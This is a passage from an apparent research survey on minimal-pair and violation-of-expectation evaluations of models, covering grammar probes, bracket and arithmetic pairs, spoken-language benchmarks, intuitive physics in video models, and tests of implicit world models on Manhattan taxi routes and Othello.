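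Tasks can also share components for reasons other than grammar. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classed two components of GPT-2 Small as specific to agreement. Restoring the signal from these components strengthened the correct preference in all three agreement tasks, but it also had a large effect on two tasks about gendered pronouns. The components may therefore carry information about nouns that the model uses for more than agreement.

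### Where internal and black-box evidence differ

Probes for parse trees show the clearest disagreement. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on each other, then tested whether models with more accurate probes also scored higher on BLiMP. Across 32 models, none of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. Two of them predicted accuracy on reflexive agreement, but a control probe that recovered only similarities in word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. A correlation on one group of paradigms is therefore weak evidence that models rely on parse trees.

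The models may have differed too little in overall BLiMP accuracy for any predictor to work well, a problem that also affects comparisons with perplexity. But the result was similar for individual sentences. On difficult pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the important connection, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time. A model can evidently contain recoverable information about sentence structure and still fail to choose the grammatical sentence.

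Pythia-1B shows the opposite problem, a change inside the model during training that its scores barely reflect. Its accuracy on the agreement pairs was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% after 143,000. At first, two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information, but later a head in layer 13 carried most of it. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the three most important heads were never the same at these two points in training. A researcher with only the test scores would have concluded that Pythia-1B learned a rule early and kept it.

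Black-box tests alone can therefore establish how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence, but not which computation produces that preference. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information, since a probe sometimes distinguishes the two sentences in a pair when the model's probabilities don't. Internal methods can't replace the tests, because a successful probe may detect information that has little effect on the output. They also require access to the activations, which the developers of closed models rarely provide. For those models, outside researchers have to vary the words and constructions in the test to check whether the model relies on shortcuts.

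## Violation tests for structures other than grammar

Researchers also use minimal pairs to test rules outside grammar. They choose a rule, build an example that follows it and a matched one that breaks it, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. They should also check that a simple baseline, such as an n-gram model, fails on the same pairs.

*IntPhys* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether video models have learned basic physics. The paper drew "a direct parallel" with work that tested language models on ungrammatical sentences instead of relying on loss or perplexity. The test's design comes from violation-of-expectation experiments in psychology, in which researchers show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and interpret longer looking at the impossible event as surprise.

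| Domain | Rule | Example of a violation | What replaces sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Every bracket closes in the right order | ( [ ) ] | Probability of the string |
| Arithmetic | The result is correct | 36 × 41 = 1486 | Probability of the equation |
| Speech | Only some sound sequences are words or sentences | "blick" instead of "brick" | An approximate probability for the recording |
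| Video | Objects obey basic physics | A ball vanishes behind a screen | Prediction error (lower is better) |
| Street directions | Only some turns exist | A turn where there is no street | Whether each turn's probability exceeds a threshold |

### Brackets and sums

Researchers write the rules of a formal language, so there is no dispute about which strings are correct. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. It compares an ordinary transformer with three structure-inducing models, which learn to build a tree for each sentence without training on annotated trees. The bracket models each had about 2 million parameters and were trained on about 100 million tokens per language.

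The violations were of three kinds, shown here with a shorter string than the real ones:

| String | Change |
|---|---|
| ( [ { } ] { } ) | None (correct) |
| ( [ } { ] { } ) | The two brackets of one pair change places |
| ( [ { { ] } } ) | Two brackets from different pairs change places |
| ( [ { } ) { } ) | One bracket becomes a different type |

One of the languages imitates number agreement. It has two ordinary types of bracket and an unspecified type that can pair with either, much as "fish" can go with "swims" or "swim".

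Every model was close to 100% accurate on strings of up to 96 tokens, the maximum length in training, but the models differed on strings of up to 192 tokens. In the language that imitates agreement, the transformer generally did worst and a model called GPST did best. GPST also lost the least accuracy as the distance between the altered brackets grew.

The order was different in English, where the transformer scored 76.3% on BLiMP and GPST scored 72.4%. The transformer also had better perplexity than the other two structure-inducing models. A researcher choosing a type of model by its English scores would therefore have picked the transformer, which handled long bracket strings worst.

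Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested OLMo-2 7B on bracket and arithmetic pairs at ten points during its training to find out which of its abilities develop at the same time as its match with activity in the left half of the human brain. Grammatical accuracy on BLiMP and the brain measure both rose sharply at around 10 billion training tokens. Arithmetic accuracy did not follow this pattern, and the model passed the bracket pairs much earlier.

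The bracket pairs may have been too easy. To make an incorrect string, the researchers exchanged two neighbouring brackets, which can leave a sequence such as "{ )" that never occurs in a correct string. As they point out, a model could reject such a string from two adjacent symbols, without tracking the nesting. Running a bigram model on the pairs would show how many of them contain this clue. (With only one type of bracket the clue disappears, because any two brackets can be neighbours.)

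The arithmetic pairs allow a different shortcut. Each wrong result is 1, 2 or 10 above or below the correct one. Only errors of 1 or 2 change the last digit. A model that could work out only the last digit would detect two thirds of the errors and guess on the rest, scoring about 83%. Reporting accuracy separately for each size of error would show whether a model was doing this.

### Spoken words and sentences

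Some models learn a language from recordings alone, without any text. These models each divide speech into their own units, so their perplexities are as hard to compare as those of text models with different tokenisers. A system that gave every sound the same label, for example, would have a perplexity of 1, since the next label would always be certain. Because of this problem, Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020) made spoken minimal pairs for these models in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*.

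One set of pairs, sWUGGY, contrasts real words with invented ones, such as "brick" and "blick". The other, sBLIMP, adapts BLiMP for speech, with pairs such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". A speech synthesiser produced all the recordings in four voices.

The researchers tried to prevent models from identifying the real word from short sound sequences alone. They used software to generate several invented words for each real one, then selected pairs so that a score based on single sounds, or on two neighbouring sounds, would favour the real word about half the time. Their first attempt met this target overall, but the scores still favoured real words that were short or frequent.

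To build a spoken language model, they first trained a network to turn each hundredth of a second of speech into a vector. A clustering program replaced each vector with one of 50 labels, and a language model then learned to predict the labels for 960 hours of audiobooks. The LSTM version gave each label sequence an ordinary probability. For the BERT version, which predicts hidden labels from those on both sides, the score was:

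score = product over all windows of P(labels in the window | labels outside it)

Each window is 15 labels long, or 0.15 seconds, and starts five labels after the previous one. Most labels therefore count three times, so the result is not a true probability, but it can still be used to rank two recordings.

| Model and input | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sound labels | 66.2% | 52.9% |
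| Best BERT, sound labels | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| BERT, phonetic transcription of the same audiobooks | 97.7% | 66.9% |
| RoBERTa, written text | 96.3% | 82.1% |

The third row helps explain the low sentence scores. That model received the correct speech sounds but reached only 66.9%, so poor recognition of sounds accounts for about 11 points of the best spoken model's shortfall. RoBERTa scored another 15 points higher, probably largely because it trained on about 3,000 times as much text. The spoken models also had little training data, so their failure on sentences is weak evidence that grammar can't be learned from sound.

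Violations can also disappear in speech. The French verb forms "aurais" and "aurait" sound the same, so a pair that differs only in these forms has no audible error. *GSLM2* (2026), which covers English, French and German, describes a filter for such pairs. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 405B to find them, and native speakers on the team reviewed a sample of 50 pairs per language.

### Physics in video

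The IntPhys test covers three rules: objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Riochet and colleagues made the videos with a game engine, in sets of four. In one set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two objects. The video is possible only if the number stays the same. Each beginning and each ending appears, pixel for pixel, in one possible and one impossible video, so a model that used only one frame from each video would score 50%.

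Riochet and colleagues used prediction error only to choose between matched videos, rather than average it as the measure, because the average depends on the resolution of the video. A model could also predict the position of every object correctly and still have a high error because it got the colours wrong. Many real events are also partly random, so even a perfect model of physics would make errors.

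The baseline networks learned from 21 hours of video showing possible events. They predicted a simplified image that marks which areas are objects, screens or background, because early versions that predicted pixels failed to produce convincing motion. Each video's score came from its least plausible moment.

The table gives error rates for a network that predicts about two seconds ahead. The "matched" column compares possible and impossible videos within a set of four. The "pooled" column gives one minus the AUC across videos from all sets.

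| Rule | Where the violation happens | Matched | Pooled | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist | In view | 7% | 37% | 18% |
| | Behind a screen | 52% | 50% | 30% |
| Objects keep their shape | In view | 11% | 43% | 22% |
| | Behind a screen | 52% | 50% | 30% |
| Paths are continuous | In view | 32% | 46% | 28% |
| | Behind a screen | 51% | 50% | 47% |

As with sentences, matching matters because some scenes are harder to predict than others. People rated each video on its own, so their error rates are more comparable to the network's pooled results, and they did better than the network on that measure in every row. The network was at chance whenever a screen hid the violation. It had evidently learned that objects in view don't jump or vanish, but it did not track hidden ones.

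Later models did much better on this test. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network that learns its own representation of video and predicts the representation of missing parts. They measured surprise as:

surprise = distance between the predicted representation of the next frames and their actual representation

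V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of the pairs from the IntPhys collection, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, performed close to chance, as did two language models that accept video.

Untrained networks with random weights, used as a simple baseline, scored 58.4% on GRASP's videos about whether objects have enough support, so those videos must contain some clues unrelated to physics. V-JEPA scored 98.1% on them, but it was not significantly better than the untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collisions, solidity and constant colour.

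Prediction error can't be used to compare V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, because V-JEPA's error is a distance within its own representation and VideoMAEv2's is a difference between pixels. A network that represented every video identically would also have zero error by V-JEPA's measure despite having learned nothing, like the speech system with a single label. V-JEPA normally learns to fill in hidden blocks. A version that was also trained to predict the end of each video, a task closer to the test, did slightly worse on IntPhys.

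The 98% result did not carry over to harder videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sets of four but uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods with objects out of sight.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos 4B, a video model from Nvidia | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
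| People, majority of three | | 96.4% |

The model scores for *IntPhys 2* are the best from about a dozen settings, so typical performance was probably even closer to chance. Limited memory may explain part of the drop, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. But a model that had learned the general rule that objects continue to exist should not lose almost all its advantage in a more realistic scene.

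Diffusion video generators learn to remove noise from videos, which allows a test closer to minimal-pair accuracy. *LikePhys* (2025) estimates a video's probability from how well a generator removes noise from it, then compares the estimates for possible and impossible versions. The generators performed poorly on complex and chaotic motion, but larger generators generally did better.

Averaging surprise over a whole clip has the same problem as summing log-probabilities over a whole sentence. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that the higher surprise for the impossible video may come from an unrelated part of the scene. It therefore measures surprise where and when the violation occurs, as Hu and colleagues measured it in the critical region of a sentence.

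### Maps and board games

Each test so far has checked whether a model prefers a valid example to an invalid one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can make valid choices almost every time without having learned the structure behind them. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" and "north". A turn is a violation if no street on the map leads that way. For each kind of training route, they used the model with the best held-out performance. Nearly 100% of these models' top-ranked turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid.

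A variant of Connect 4 shows why predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the game's structure. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A column becomes illegal only when it is full, so a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one seventh will still predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

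The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, suggests a better test for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them (a deterministic finite automaton). If two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea, and counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

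The compression test uses two different routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. The same onward directions are possible after both, so the model should accept the same continuations. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after the first route and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. A single rejection counted as a failure.

The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations truly separate the two states, and recall is the share of these for which the model makes the same distinction. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

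| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random routes | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low recall in the first two rows partly results from the training data. It is reasonable for a model trained only on shortest routes to give a legal detour a probability below 1%. This can't explain the third row, where the model was trained on all kinds of routes and still failed the compression test half the time. The same model scored 100% when the researchers limited that test to one step.

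To test whether these failures matter in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so at 1% roughly a third of routes would include a detour. About the same share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes more than 95% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

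The researchers also drew the map implied by that model's directions. It included streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

A model can pass these tests. A transformer trained on randomly generated games of Othello, a board game, scored at least 98% on all three measures. Another, trained on championship games, scored 0% on compression, although both models almost always predicted legal moves. Strong players use only a small part of what the rules allow, so their games may give a model too little evidence to work out the rest.

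Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 21% on compression. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to ask the model whether each further statement was possible. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from how the model answers questions, as in prompted grammar tests.

### What grammar makes easy

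Grammar is practical to test this way because linguists agree on many of its rules, violations take almost no effort to make, and millions of native speakers can check the result. Each of the other domains lacks at least one of these advantages.

Researchers agree least about the rules for video. Few people would dispute that "The keys is here" is ungrammatical, but researchers differ on whether a sudden change of colour violates physics. Garrido and colleagues treat constant colour as one of the physical properties a model should learn, whereas *LeWorldModel* (2026) classes a sudden colour change as a visual disturbance and reserves "physical" for objects that jump to a new location. Surprise at a colour change is therefore evidence of learned physics only under the first definition.

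The work needed to make each item limits how many a test can include. Software can generate BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs from word lists, whereas *IntPhys 2* has 1,416 videos, each rendered in a detailed 3D scene. Bordes and colleagues warn that scores for individual physical rules fluctuate because each rule is tested on few videos.

Human judges are less useful when they can't perceive the violation. In the original IntPhys videos, people did little better than guessing when the break in an object's path was hidden behind a screen. The labels are correct because a game engine generated the videos, but a model that fails on them may be doing no worse than a person. Researchers can judge models against the laws of physics or against human perception, and the two standards give different scores.

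Maps and board games have exact rules, so the researcher doesn't need judges. The tests of Vafa and colleagues need those rules to list which continuations are legal from every state. They also depend on the threshold for accepting a step. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) removes the threshold by searching for adversarial sequences, which are valid sequences chosen to make the model produce an illegal step. Both methods need a formal description of what is legal, and nobody has one for most of the subjects that people ask chatbots about.
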